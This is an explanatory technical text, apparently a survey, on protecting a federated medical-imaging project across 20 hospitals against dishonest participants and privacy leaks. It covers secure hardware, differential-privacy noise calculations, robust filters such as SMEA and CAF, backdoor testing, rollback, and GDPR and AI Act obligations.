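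Any filtering rule can run inside a trusted execution environment, including the median, Krum with neighbour mixing, and rules designed for noisy updates. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025) lists heavy overhead, difficult debugging and no support for graphics processors as drawbacks. These drawbacks matter less for filtering than for training, since computing the median of nine visible updates took a fraction of a millisecond.

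Google, Meta and the FeTS brain tumour project have all used sealed hardware on a large scale. FeTS computed only a weighted average inside the hardware, but it could have switched to a median by changing the program and asking the hospitals to approve the new program's hash.

The main weakness is that everything depends on the chip. Allouah and colleagues note that flaws in such hardware have sometimes compromised the privacy it is meant to protect. An attacker who extracted a signing key could fake the report and receive the updates directly. The machine's owner also has physical access to it and controls everything outside the sealed area, including the storage for the program's encrypted records. If the owner could rerun a round of averaging without one hospital, the difference between the two results would reveal that hospital's update. The program therefore has to recognise and refuse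 old messages, which it can do by giving each session a fresh random number.

### Whether the hospitals need a filter

The size limit already prevents much of the damage that a filter would stop. Suppose 18 honest hospitals send updates of size 1 in the same direction, and two dishonest ones send reversed updates at the limit of 1.5. The average is (18 − 3)/20 = 0.75, compared with 0.9 if the two had sent nothing, so training slows but still moves in the right direction. The attack does more damage if the honest updates point in different directions and partly cancel out, but that is also when a filter is most likely to discard honest hospitals' updates. None of these filters has been shown to stop an error planted in the model's results for a rare disease.

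The hospitals therefore keep the plain sum with size proofs, which is also easier to combine with noise. They will simulate similarity scores on public images, and adopt them only if they stop attacks that the size limit misses without lowering accuracy for the specialist centres' patients. Other projects may choose differently:

| Approach | What it relies on | Cost | What it reveals | Best suited to |
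|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity scores on secret shares (RFLPA) | Clean, representative reference images; most participants do not collude | 82.5 MB and a few minutes per participant for 1.6 million parameters | One score per participant | One coordinator with good reference data |
| Two servers (ABBR) | Servers that follow the protocol and never collude | 17 seconds and 0.7 GB between servers for 16 participants | Which updates pass, and how much the servers shrink them | Projects with two independent operators |
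| Sums of small groups | Few enough dishonest participants to leave most groups clean | Little more than secure aggregation | The sum of every group | Large projects, where even a small group has many members |
| Sealed processor | The chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the machine | Fast filtering, but special hardware and a review of the program | Only the new model, unless the hardware fails | Projects that need a median or expect to change the rule |

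## Adding noise for differential privacy

The hospitals have hidden their individual updates, but the university still sees the sum, the other hospitals see each new model, and outside users can query the finished one. Any of them might work out whether a certain patient's scan was in the training data. Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit what they can learn. The noise lowers accuracy, and in some designs it also makes dishonest participants harder to detect.

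### What differential privacy guarantees

Training involves chance, so the same images can produce many different models. Differential privacy requires that replacing one record barely changes how likely each outcome is. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, give the standard definition. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

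P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

Here e is about 2.718, and ε is the privacy budget. Suppose that models trained without a certain scan are unusually confident about it 10% of the time. If the training data include the scan, this figure can rise to at most 11% with a budget of 0.1 and 27% with a budget of 1. At a budget of about 2.3 the limit reaches 100%, so it no longer restricts the figure in this example.

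The second number, δ, is a small allowance for failure and must be well below one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a procedure that published one of a hospital's 1,000 images at random would satisfy the definition with an ε of 0 and a δ of 0.001, even though it would expose one patient completely.

Differential privacy can protect either a single record or everything one participant holds. Protecting single records gives a patient with three scans a weaker guarantee, with a budget of about 3ε. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, add that a specialised hospital's records resemble one another, so noise meant for single records may not hide what they have in common. But in the invented project, protecting a whole hospital would take 1,000 times as much noise, because replacing all its images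 can change its average gradient 1,000 times as much as replacing one.

### Noise from the coordinator or from each hospital

To protect single records, each hospital computes a gradient for every image, shrinks any gradient larger than a limit C, and averages the results. Replacing one of 1,000 images can then change the hospital's average by at most 2C/1,000, and the noise only has to mask a change of that size. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, give the standard deviation of the noise that each hospital needs for every parameter:

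σ = 2C × √(2T × ln(1/δ)) / (m × ε)

where T is the number of rounds and m the number of records in each hospital. With a C of 1, 100 rounds, a δ of 0.00001 and an ε of 1, σ is about 0.096. That sounds small, but the noise affects all 1,000,000 parameters, so its overall size is 0.096 × √1,000,000 = 96. An honest gradient has a size of at most 1.

A coordinator that the hospitals trust can add the noise once, after averaging their gradients. With 20 hospitals, one image can change the average only a twentieth as much as it changes its own hospital's gradient, so a twentieth of the noise is enough.

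| Who adds the noise | Size of the noise in each hospital's message | Size of the noise in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital | 96 | 21 |
| A trusted coordinator | 0 | 4.8 |

When each hospital adds its own noise, the 20 sets partly cancel, but the average still contains √20 times as much noise as it would with a trusted coordinator. The error grows with the square of the noise, so it is 20 times as large.

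Even noise of 4.8 is larger than the gradient, but training adds up many rounds. Over 100 rounds, the random noise grows to about 48, while gradients that always pointed the same way would add up to 100. If each hospital adds its own noise, the total noise is about 215, more than twice the gradients' largest possible total. A privacy budget of 10 would divide these noise figures by ten but would also let the probability of an outcome change by a factor of 22,000.

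The calculation assumes that each hospital sends one gradient per round. In ordinary federated averaging, each hospital takes 100 local steps per round, which makes it hard to limit how much one image influences the result. Sending single gradients usually requires more rounds, and 600 rounds would need about 2.4 times as much noise per round as 100 rounds.

### How noise hides a dishonest update

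Suppose four honest hospitals have updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 for one parameter, and a dishonest one sends −4. The dishonest value stands out, and the median is 1.0. Now suppose the honest hospitals add noise of 4, −6, 3 and −2 before sending their updates:

| Hospital | Update | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Honest | 1.0 | −5.0 |
| Honest | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Honest | 1.0 | −1.0 |
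| Dishonest | – | −4.0 |

The lowest value now comes from an honest hospital. The median is −1.0, so the filter returns a result with the wrong sign. Allouah and colleagues call this noise artificial heterogeneity in *Robustness, Efficiency, or Privacy*, because it makes similar hospitals look as if they treated different patients.

Noise also weakens size limits. If honest updates with noise have a size of about 96, the coordinator has to accept updates that large. Two dishonest hospitals can then leave out the noise and each send an update of size 96 in the same direction, which moves the average by 2 × 96/20 = 9.6 in a round. With a limit of 1, they could move it by only 0.1.

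None of this happens when a trusted coordinator adds the noise last, because it can filter the updates first.

### An early result that was too pessimistic

In the first theoretical study of the problem, *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) concluded that privacy and robustness are barely compatible in large models. They assumed that each participant adds its own noise, and asked when a robust aggregation rule can still guarantee a result that points roughly in the direction of the true gradient.

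The only known way to prove this guarantee was to check that honest updates don't spread too widely compared with the size of the true gradient. For a rule that averages the n − f updates lying closest together, where f is the number of dishonest participants, the spread may be at most (n − f)/(√8 × f) times the gradient. For the 20 hospitals, two of them dishonest, the limit is 3.2. Even if the true gradient has the largest size allowed, the noise alone contributes

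√(8d × ln(1.25/δ)) / (ε × b)

where d is the number of parameters and b the number of images used in the step. With all 1,000 images and a budget of 1 for a single round, this comes to 9.7, three times the limit. Each hospital would need more than 3,000 images. For ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues put the requirement at more than 5,000 images per step.

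Their experiments showed the conflict in a much smaller model, with 69 parameters, trained to recognise phishing websites. Five of the 11 participants were dishonest, and the privacy budget was 0.2 per step. With 50 examples per step, training worked despite either the noise or the attack, but not both together, while with 500 it worked despite both. Guerraoui and colleagues therefore called the problem an antagonism rather than a strict impossibility, though they considered 500 examples unreasonably many for a task that needed only 10 without noise or attackers.

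The theory was too pessimistic because the condition on the spread is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule that fails it may still work. Guerraoui and colleagues acknowledged this but had no better test. They also examined each round separately, whereas an algorithm can reduce the noise before filtering by averaging gradients over many rounds. They found that the training error grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but privacy causes this even when every participant is honest.

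### The three-way lower bound

The 2023 paper by Allouah and colleagues separates the cost of combining the two goals from the cost of each one alone. They proved that no algorithm, however clever, can guarantee an error below the order of

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) × 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) × G²

The bound leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The error is how much worse the model does on the honest participants' training data than the best possible model. G measures heterogeneity as the typical distance between an honest participant's gradient and the average of the honest participants' gradients.

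The first term is the error due to privacy alone. It grows with the number of parameters, d, because each one needs noise, and it falls with the number of participants because their noise partly cancels. It falls even faster with m, the number of records each participant holds, because each record then has less influence.

The last term is the error due to robustness alone, which is unavoidable when honest hospitals differ. It doesn't depend on the noise or the amount of data.

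The middle term appears only when a project requires both privacy and robustness. In the proof, 17 hospitals have records that all equal +1, two have records that all equal −1, and one has arbitrary records. The coordinator can't tell whether the dishonest hospitals are the two with −1 records or two of the 17. According to the proof, an algorithm accurate enough in both cases would also reveal the last hospital's average more precisely than differential privacy allows.

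The theorem has several conditions:

- The coordinator is curious, so everything an honest participant sends must be differentially private for each of its records.
- Fewer than half of the participants are dishonest.
- The task is to estimate the average of the records, with squared distance as the error, and G is at least 1.
- ε is at most 1/(4√(2n × ln(m + 1))), which is 0.015 for the 20 hospitals.
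- δ is also very small, below about 6 in a million here.
- The algorithm guarantees an error of at most (f + 1)/(100(n − f)), or 0.0017 here.

A budget of 0.015 is far smaller than anyone would use for a model of this size. The noise would hide everything the hospitals could learn from 20,000 images. Allouah and colleagues say that another proof technique would remove the conditions on ε, δ and the error but give a somewhat weaker bound. They also designed an algorithm whose error matches the formula up to a logarithmic factor for budgets up to ln(1/δ), or about 11.5 if δ is 0.00001. That result covers problems with a single best solution, which neural networks generally don't have.

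### The joint cost for 20 hospitals

The matching algorithm uses smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). For every group of n − f participants, the coordinator finds the direction in which their updates differ most and measures how much they differ along it. It then averages the updates from the group with the smallest difference.

SMEA suits noisy updates because privacy noise spreads equally in all directions, so very little of it lies along any one direction chosen in advance. Dishonest participants, by contrast, do the most harm by pushing together in one direction. The guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean depend instead on the differences summed over all parameters, which include all the noise, so their bounds on the joint error from privacy and robustness contain an extra factor of d.

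For the 20 hospitals and a budget of 1, the formulas give these values:

| Source of error | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy alone | d/(ε²nm²) | 0.05 |
| Both goals, with SMEA | (f/n) × 1/(ε²m²) | 0.0000001 |
| Both goals, with the median | (f/n) × d/(ε²m²) | 0.1 |
| Robustness alone | (f/n) × G² | 0.1 × G² |

With SMEA, the extra error from combining privacy and robustness is f/d, or two millionths, of the error from privacy alone. With the median, it is about f times the error from privacy alone, which is twice as much in the hospitals' case. These ratios hold for any privacy budget, but they come from formulas that omit constants. The median may do better than its bound, and SMEA may still increase the error from privacy by a fixed percentage that the formula doesn't show.

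The number of groups SMEA must check grows exponentially with the number of dishonest participants, which rules it out for large projects. With 100 participants, 10 of them dishonest, there are 17 trillion groups. With 20 hospitals, two of them dishonest, there are only 190, and the coordinator can find each group's largest spread from an 18-by-18 table of products between updates, so the computation is feasible for this project. The obstacle for the hospitals is that SMEA requires each noisy update, and they have chosen to show the university only a sum.

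### CafCor

A newer design reduces the noise in the average without a trusted coordinator. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, call it CafCor. It assumes that each pair of participants shares a secret random seed, which they can agree on once before training, much as they do for the masks in secure aggregation. A round then works like this:

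1. Each participant computes its average gradient and shrinks it if it exceeds the limit.
2. For each partner, it generates noise from their shared seed. One of the two adds this noise and the other subtracts it.
3. It adds some noise of its own, which doesn't cancel.
4. It blends the result with those of earlier rounds, which smooths out random variation, and sends it.
5. The coordinator filters the noisy updates and averages them.

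If three hospitals have updates of 7, 12 and 5, they might send 8, 13 and 3 after adding the shared noise, which still total 24. CafCor's noise is large enough to protect privacy. Unlike the masks used in secure aggregation, it leaves the messages roughly comparable, so a filter can still detect a message that pushes strongly in one direction.

The filter, CAF, replaces SMEA's search through every group with a few simple steps. It starts by giving every update a weight of 1. It then computes the weighted average, finds the direction of greatest spread, and lowers each update's weight according to its squared distance from the average along that direction, with the farthest update's weight dropping to 0. CAF repeats these steps until the total weight falls below n − 2f, then returns the average from the round with the smallest spread. This takes at most 2f repetitions, or four for the 20 hospitals.

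Given the five values from the previous section (0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 3.0 and −50 from a dishonest hospital), CAF first removes the −50 and then returns 1.49, close to the honest hospitals' average of 1.5. The median was 1.0, which did not reflect the specialist hospital's 3.0. But CAF can also go wrong if the dishonest hospital sends −0.5. The specialist's value is then farthest from the average and loses its weight first, and CAF returns 0.87.

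The table shows how much error theory predicts the noise will cause in each design with 20 participants, two of them dishonest. It sets the error with a trusted coordinator to 1. The theory's formulas leave out constants and assume that the noise protects all the data a participant holds.

| Design | Error caused by noise |
|---|---|
| Trusted coordinator, nobody dishonest | 1 |
| CafCor | f + 1 = 3 |
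| Each participant adds only its own noise, nobody dishonest | n = 20 |
| CafCor with the trimmed mean instead of CAF | f × n = 40 |

CafCor does not match a trusted coordinator, partly because dishonest participants might not subtract the noise they share with honest ones. They can also give their seeds to the coordinator, which lets it remove that shared noise from honest participants' updates. The figure of 3 accounts for both behaviors.

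### How private the CafCor experiments were

Allouah and colleagues tested CafCor with 100 participants, including five attackers who shifted their updates slightly but kept them within the spread of honest ones. CafCor reached 83% accuracy on small greyscale images of handwritten digits and 72% on similar images of clothing. Ordinary averaging with a trusted coordinator and no attackers matched these figures. When participants added only their own noise, accuracy was about 30% at best, even without attackers.

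Those results assume that the dishonest participants keep their seeds secret from the coordinator. When all five revealed them, accuracy fell by 8% on the digits and barely changed on the clothing. With ten dishonest participants, the loss from collusion was larger, particularly on the digits.

The privacy guarantees were very weak, with budgets of 27.8 for the digits with five attackers, 26.4 with ten, and 39.6 for the clothing. A budget of 27.8 lets the probability of an outcome change by a factor of more than a trillion, so the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing. The noise may still stop known attacks, but the experiments didn't test that. The experiments protected whole participants, which is harder than protecting single records, but the digits are an easy task on which ordinary federated averaging exceeds 99% accuracy. All honest participants had similar data, so the comparison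 doesn't show how CafCor would treat a specialist hospital whose data differ from the others'.

A second experiment was closer in size to the hospitals' situation and compared CAF with other filters. It used 10 honest participants with differing data and up to five dishonest ones. A trusted coordinator added the noise, with a privacy budget of 13.7 per record. When attackers swapped labels, CAF reached about 90%, nearly the same as training without attackers, while the best of the median, the trimmed mean and a related rule barely passed 50%. When attackers reversed their updates, CAF reached nearly 80%. This supports the theoretical claim that the choice of filter matters a great deal once updates contain noise.

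### When privacy and robustness help each other

Privacy and robustness can support each other when the coordinator is trusted. Allouah and colleagues (2023) credit this finding to Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) and Hopkins and colleagues (2022). Under differential privacy, replacing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so replacing five changes it by a factor of at most e^(5ε). With a privacy budget of ε = 0.1, that limit is about 1.65, so five false records can't do much harm.

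The same reasoning applies to whole participants if the guarantee covers them. Suppose the model would misread a rare tumour in 1% of training runs. With a privacy budget of 0.5 per hospital, two dishonest hospitals could raise this to at most about 2.7%, whatever they sent. This would limit even the rare-disease errors that get past size limits and filters. But for 20 hospitals and a million parameters, the noise would be about 2,000 times that of the trusted coordinator in the first table, and the model would learn nothing. A project with millions of phones has a much better chance of training a useful model under such a guarantee.

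A guarantee for single records protects against a few mislabelled scans but not against a hospital that controls 1,000 of them. It also limits how much the model can learn from patients with rare diseases. In the earlier example, adding the only scan of a certain tumour raised the model's success rate on that tumour from 10% to 95%. With a privacy budget of 1, the rate could rise to at most 27%.

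Robustness can help privacy in return. If a few changed records hardly affect a result, a small amount of noise is enough to hide them. This works when honest records resemble one another, but it can fail when they don't. Suppose five participants send −1, −1, x, 1 and 1. The median equals x, so if the third participant's value changes from −1 to 1, the median moves by 2, while the average moves by only 0.4. A coordinator that uses the median would need five times as much noise as one that uses the average.

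Xiang and colleagues warn that, because of such jumps, adding noise after a robust rule may prevent training from settling near a good model. Their algorithm, ByzULDP, first blends each participant's message with the previous round's noisy result. If that result makes up 90% of the blend, the jump in the median shrinks from 2 to 0.2, so the algorithm can add less noise. The method works only when the privacy guarantee covers whole participants.

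Xiang and colleagues also proved a lower bound for a trusted coordinator, in which dishonest participants raise the error due to privacy by a factor of 1 + f/n, or 1.1 for the 20 hospitals. The bound also includes only the honest participants' data, and having 18 honest hospitals instead of 20 raises this error by another 23%. ByzULDP matches the bound for problems with a single best solution. With a trusted coordinator, privacy and robustness therefore still conflict slightly when participants differ, but far less than when the median has to filter noisy updates.

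### Errors on new patients

The lower bounds concern training error, which measures how well the model fits the data it learned from, but hospitals care about how well it works for future patients. The difference between a model's error on new data and its training error is its generalisation error, which noise affects differently from training error.

Boudou and colleagues studied this difference when each participant adds its own noise and the coordinator uses SMEA. More noise increases the generalisation error when privacy is weak but reduces it, eventually to zero, when privacy is strong. The change comes where ε is of the same order as √ln(1/δ), which is about 3 if δ is 0.00001, although the theory doesn't fix the exact point.

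The proof describes an attack that explains both effects. The dishonest participants can read every message that honest ones send. They run membership inference on one record, then choose their updates based on the result, so that this record has an unusually large effect on the model. While they can still detect the record, more noise lets them send more extreme updates without standing out. Once the noise hides the record, they can no longer make their attack depend on it.

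Boudou and colleagues observed this rise and fall in experiments with seven participants who each had 200 examples, one of the participants being dishonest. The results matched the theory well for simple models trained on artificial data and handwritten digits. A small neural network trained on colour photographs showed a similar but less regular pattern.

A model can have a low generalisation error and still perform badly. If it misclassifies 5% of training images and 10% of new ones, its generalisation error is 5 percentage points. If heavy noise makes it misclassify 45% of both, its generalisation error is zero, but the model is useless. Boudou and colleagues also say that practical privacy budgets usually fall in the weak range, where noise makes both kinds of error worse. Their finding is therefore more useful for correcting the theory than for guiding a hospital project.

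| Result | Who adds the noise | Kind of error | Effect of combining the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerraoui and colleagues | Participants | Training error | Large models seem to need impractically many examples per step |
| Allouah and colleagues, 2023 | Participants | Training error | Small extra cost with SMEA, large in the bounds for the median |
| Allouah and colleagues, 2025 | Participants, mostly cancelling | Training error in theory, accuracy on test images in experiments | Close to a trusted coordinator if few are dishonest |
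| Xiang and colleagues | Trusted coordinator | Training error | Privacy costs slightly more |
| Boudou and colleagues | Participants | Generalisation error | More noise hurts if privacy is weak and helps if it is strong |

### Noise in the hospitals' project

Alternatively, secure aggregation lets the 20 hospitals share the work of adding noise. The sum needs total noise of size 96. If each hospital adds noise of size 23, the 18 honest ones together supply enough, even if the two dishonest ones add none. The university then never sees an exact sum, and the average contains about as much noise as it would with a trusted coordinator.

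The noise conflicts with the size limit on updates because it would increase the size of an honest update to about 23. The limit would have to rise from 1 to at least 23, which would let two dishonest hospitals move the average by 2.3 in a round instead of 0.1. Separate proofs that each hospital drew its noise at random would solve this problem, but they would add to the computing time.

The hospitals therefore keep the limit at 1 and let the university add the noise to the sum before it sends out the new model. The noise protects patients from the other hospitals and outside users, while secure aggregation still hides each hospital's gradient from the university. The university sees the exact sum in every round, which the hospitals accept because the sum combines 20,000 images. They also rely on the university to add the noise correctly, since they already assume it follows the protocol.

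Noise of 4.8 may still be too much for a model of 1,000,000 parameters. The hospitals could start from a network trained on public images and adjust only 10,000 of its parameters, which would reduce the noise to 0.48 at the same privacy budget. They will test both versions on public images with budgets from 1 to 10, and measure accuracy on rare diseases separately because noise is most likely to reduce it there.

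## Judging whether the trained model is safe to use

The hospitals have hidden their updates, limited their size and added noise, but a persistent attacker could still have trained the model to get a rare diagnosis wrong. Before doctors rely on the model, testers have to check it without seeing the training images or the individual updates. They can use the successive versions of the model, the hospitals' own patients, and images from outside the project.

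### Asking every hospital to test the model

Every hospital has labelled images of its own patients and can try each new version of the model on them. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, built a defence on this idea. It needs only the shared model, so it works with secure aggregation. The testers don't know which error an attacker may have planted, so they look for a sudden change in the model's mistakes:

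1. The coordinator sends the new version to a group of participants.
2. Each tester runs the new version and the previous one on its own data. For every label, it counts how often the model misses that label and how often the model assigns it wrongly.
3. It compares the change in these error rates with the changes between earlier accepted versions.
4. If the latest change is an outlier, it votes to reject the new version.
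5. If enough testers vote to reject, the coordinator discards the new version and returns to the previous one.

Suppose the share of pneumonia scans that the model misses at one hospital has moved by at most one percentage point in each recent round. If it then jumps from 6% to 14%, the hospital votes to reject, even if overall accuracy has hardly changed.

Andreina and colleagues simulated an attacker that enlarged one update to replace the whole model in a single round. In a task with small colour photographs and 100 participants, the backdoor made the model label cars against a striped background as birds. In a handwriting task with 3,550 participants, it made the model misread a whole class of characters. Ten participants tested each version, and five votes were enough to reject it. None of the testers had images of the kind the backdoor targeted, but planting the backdoor also disturbed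 the model's other predictions. With a history of 20 versions, the testers caught every attack in the main experiment and wrongly rejected no more than 3% of good models. A coordinator testing alone also caught every attack, but it rejected 11% to 19% of good models in the photograph task. With a history of ten versions, every attack in the handwriting task succeeded.

Some attackers knew the method and adjusted their updates until the updates passed the test on the attackers' own data. Working alone, the coordinator missed a third of these attacks in two of the three set-ups. The participants missed 11% in one set-up and none in the others, presumably because an attacker cannot tune its update to data it has never seen.

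The 20 hospitals have to choose a quorum that allows for false votes. If two dishonest hospitals and up to three mistaken honest ones could vote against a good model, the quorum should be at least six. In the experiments, at least half of the testers noticed most of the tuned attacks. Half of the 18 honest hospitals would be nine, so the quorum should be at most nine.

These results provide little evidence about the attack that worries the hospitals most. Their size limit already prevents anyone from replacing the model in one round, but an attacker can stay within the limit and change the model slightly in every round. Each version that passes becomes part of the history used to judge the next. The noise added for differential privacy also makes honest error rates fluctuate, which hides small changes. Voting is a poor safeguard for rare diseases too, because if only three hospitals treat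 a disease, their votes fall short of any quorum between six and nine. The hospitals therefore let any single member demand a closer investigation, but not block a version on its own.

A vote reveals little about a hospital's patients, and the hospitals could hide their individual votes by adding them up under secure aggregation, with a proof that each is 0 or 1. Detailed scores are more useful, but they also reveal more. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring performance for every site and patient subgroup, with confidence intervals, and halting the training if the gaps exceed a limit set in advance. Scores of this kind exposed the wrong tumour outlines at FeTS Site 48. But a hospital that reports one error in one case of a disease reveals to the university that it has exactly one patient with that disease. Such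 small samples are also weak evidence of how well the model works. If it reads all three of a hospital's cases correctly, its true success rate could still be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level.

### Collecting test cases of rare diseases

A large random test set can easily contain no patient whom a planted error affects. If the error affects one patient in 2,000, the chance that 1,000 random patients include none of them is

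(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

The hospitals would need about 6,000 random patients for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then they would probably not notice, because a model with 95% accuracy makes about 300 ordinary mistakes on 6,000 patients.

They need to collect cases of the disease on purpose. Suppose the model normally misses 10% of them, and an attacker has raised this to 50%, for instance by making it fail on scans from one common make of machine. The binomial formula shows how many cases a useful test needs:

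| Test cases of the disease | Alarm if the model misses | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 or more | 0.9% | 50% |
| 10 | 4 or more | 1.3% | 83% |
| 20 | 6 or more | 1.1% | 98% |

Finding 20 cases of a disease that affects one in 2,000 would take a random sample of about 40,000 patients. A specialist centre outside the project might have 20 cases in its archive.

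The participants must not see the test images, because an attacker who had them could train its update to pass the test. Announcing the result after every round would also let an attacker adjust its updates by trial and error. The hospitals should therefore use one set of images to monitor training and keep another to test the finished model.

Testing the model on a central set of images finds only errors that someone thought to look for. Testing 20 cases of each of 100 diseases takes 2,000 images. Doing so for five makes of scanner takes 10,000, and none of them will contain the bright square that an attacker has trained the model to misread. The test doesn't weaken the privacy of the participants' patients, but it requires other patients' images to be held in one place, with their own legal basis and protection.

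### Searching the model for hidden triggers

Testers can also look for a trigger without knowing what it looks like. Neural Cleanse, an earlier method that *FedBAP* (2025) cites, uses a set of clean images to search, for each label, for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any image. In a normal model, this pattern is usually large. If the model needs a change of about 1,000 pixels to label any scan "pneumonia", "fracture" or "tumour", but only 40 pixels in a corner to label it "healthy", someone has probably planted a backdoor.

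The search uses only the finished model and some public images, so it reveals no more than anyone with a copy of the model could find out. It works best for small artificial triggers. If a backdoor makes the model misclassify a rare disease, the disease itself is the trigger, so there is no small pattern to find. Comparing labels also works poorly if the model has only two. A clean result therefore doesn't show that a model is safe. Wang and colleagues' proof implies that no known method can quickly rule out every hidden error.

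Researchers are still working on ways to detect backdoors during training. In *Your Neighbors Know* (2026), for example, participants in a network without a central coordinator use their local neighbourhoods to detect them.

### Going back to an earlier version

If a test fails, the hospitals can return to a version of the model from before the attack. Ellrott and colleagues advise projects to write and test a plan for responding to poisoning, including such a rollback. Saved versions need little storage. At four bytes per parameter, each version takes up 4 megabytes, so saving one from each of 100 rounds takes up 400 megabytes.

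Deciding how far back to go is harder. In the earlier rough calculation, an error that no honest hospital corrected grew by 0.1 per round and changed the diagnosis once it passed 1. After nine rounds the error would have reached 0.9, but the model saved then would still pass a test of its diagnoses. The hospitals should instead compare how much probability each saved version gives to the correct diagnosis on the rare test cases, and return to a version saved before that probability began to fall.

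A rollback can weaken privacy. If the hospitals return to version 40 and repeat the next round without a hospital they suspect, the university can subtract the new sum from the old one and get roughly that hospital's update, even if that hospital did nothing wrong. The contract can require the university to delete each exact sum after publishing the noisy model, but the hospitals would have to trust it to do so. Starting again from different parameters is safer but discards all the completed rounds.

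Discarded rounds also count towards the privacy budget, because participants have already seen the models from those rounds. If the hospitals planned 100 rounds with a budget of 1 and repeat 60 of them with the same noise, the budget rises to about 1.26.

### Finding the source and removing its effect

Ellrott and colleagues suggest checking which sites were supplying data when performance changed. This may work if sites join and leave during training, but all 20 hospitals take part in every round, and the masks prevent the university from tracing a bad update to the hospital that sent it.

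An auditor can do the tracing inside the hospitals. If the university stores the commitment that each hospital sends under ACORN and the hospital keeps the update itself, the auditor can check one against the other. The auditor then repeats the training for that round and compares the results, which requires the hospital to have recorded the software, images and random choices it used. Ellrott and colleagues recommend recording the versions of the model code and dataset anyway, and *Safeguarding biomedical AI* lists logging among the requirements for robust federated learning.

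This check would expose a hospital that invented its update, but the auditor would have to look at the images to find wrong labels. Although the university learns only the auditor's verdict, the auditor sees confidential data at every hospital under investigation and so should be part of the threat model.

Subtracting the bad updates from the finished model does not undo the harm, because later updates depended on them. Suppose the right value for a parameter is 10, and in each round the honest hospitals move it halfway to 10. Starting from 0, it reaches 5 and then 7.5. If an attacker adds 4 in the first round, the parameter reaches 9, and the honest hospitals then move it to 9.5. Subtracting the attacker's 4 gives 5.5, not the 7.5 that honest training would have produced. Under secure aggregation, the university sees only the combined update, so it doesn't know that the attacker added 4.

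Federated unlearning is meant to remove a participant's influence without repeating all of the training. Ellrott and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will trigger it, such as a data error, a site leaving or a patient withdrawing consent. For a poisoned model, the most reliable option is to retrain from a clean version without the attacker. The size proofs for 100 new rounds would take each hospital about eight hours of computing, a modest amount for a diagnostic model.

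### Data protection law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to each hospital's training even though the images stay in place. It gives most duties to the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. Jacquemin (2026) explains in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* that hospitals that decide this together may be joint controllers. Wherever the data are stored, the university may be another joint controller if it shares in those decisions, or a processor if it only acts on the hospitals' instructions.

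The GDPR applies to a model update if the update counts as personal data, and people disagree about whether it does. CVDLINK's *Linking health data with trust* (2026), a page from an EU-funded heart project, says that model updates "carry no personal information". Jacquemin reports that legal reviewers think local models and updates will often remain personal data but are less certain about the combined model. The reconstruction and membership attacks described earlier support the reviewers. So do the European regulators who have looked at federated learning, including Sweden's IMY, and the EU briefing that warns against treating updates as anonymous. In a more general opinion from December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that a model can be anonymous if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. Failed attacks on the hospitals' own model would therefore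 be useful legal evidence as well as technical reassurance.

A recent ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may favour secure aggregation. According to Jacquemin, the court held that coded data may not count as personal data for someone who lacks the information needed to identify the people concerned. A university that receives only masked numbers and a sum can argue more easily that it holds no personal data than one that receives every update, but it is also less able to detect an attack.

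The hospitals will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for large-scale processing of health data. In it, they can set out the risks of hiding the updates and of showing them, and justify their choice.

### The AI Act and the European Health Data Space

The EU's AI Act sets safety requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists itself, such as certain public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety laws. A Mondaq note for life sciences companies places AI medical devices under the later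 date.

Of the two articles that matter most to the hospitals, Article 10 covers data quality. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Developers must also document where the data came from, look for biases and identify gaps. Datasets may meet these standards in combination, which suits a federation because no single hospital needs to have patients of every kind. The European Commission's *Recital 69* recognises training where the data are held as a way to protect privacy, but "without prejudice" to the duties on data governance, so federated learning does not exempt developers from those duties.

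Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, developers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pre-trained components. The wording fits federated learning badly. It refers to "unauthorised third parties", but a dishonest hospital is an authorised participant. It also uses "model poisoning" for tampering with pre-trained components, while researchers in this field use the term for a participant that rewrites its update. A lawyer could argue that a harmful update is neither training data nor a pre-trained component, but this defence would be weak, because the article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and an intruder on a hospital's server is clearly unauthorised. Even so, the wording leaves a gap, and *Robustness and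 Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte et al., also finds shortcomings in these provisions.

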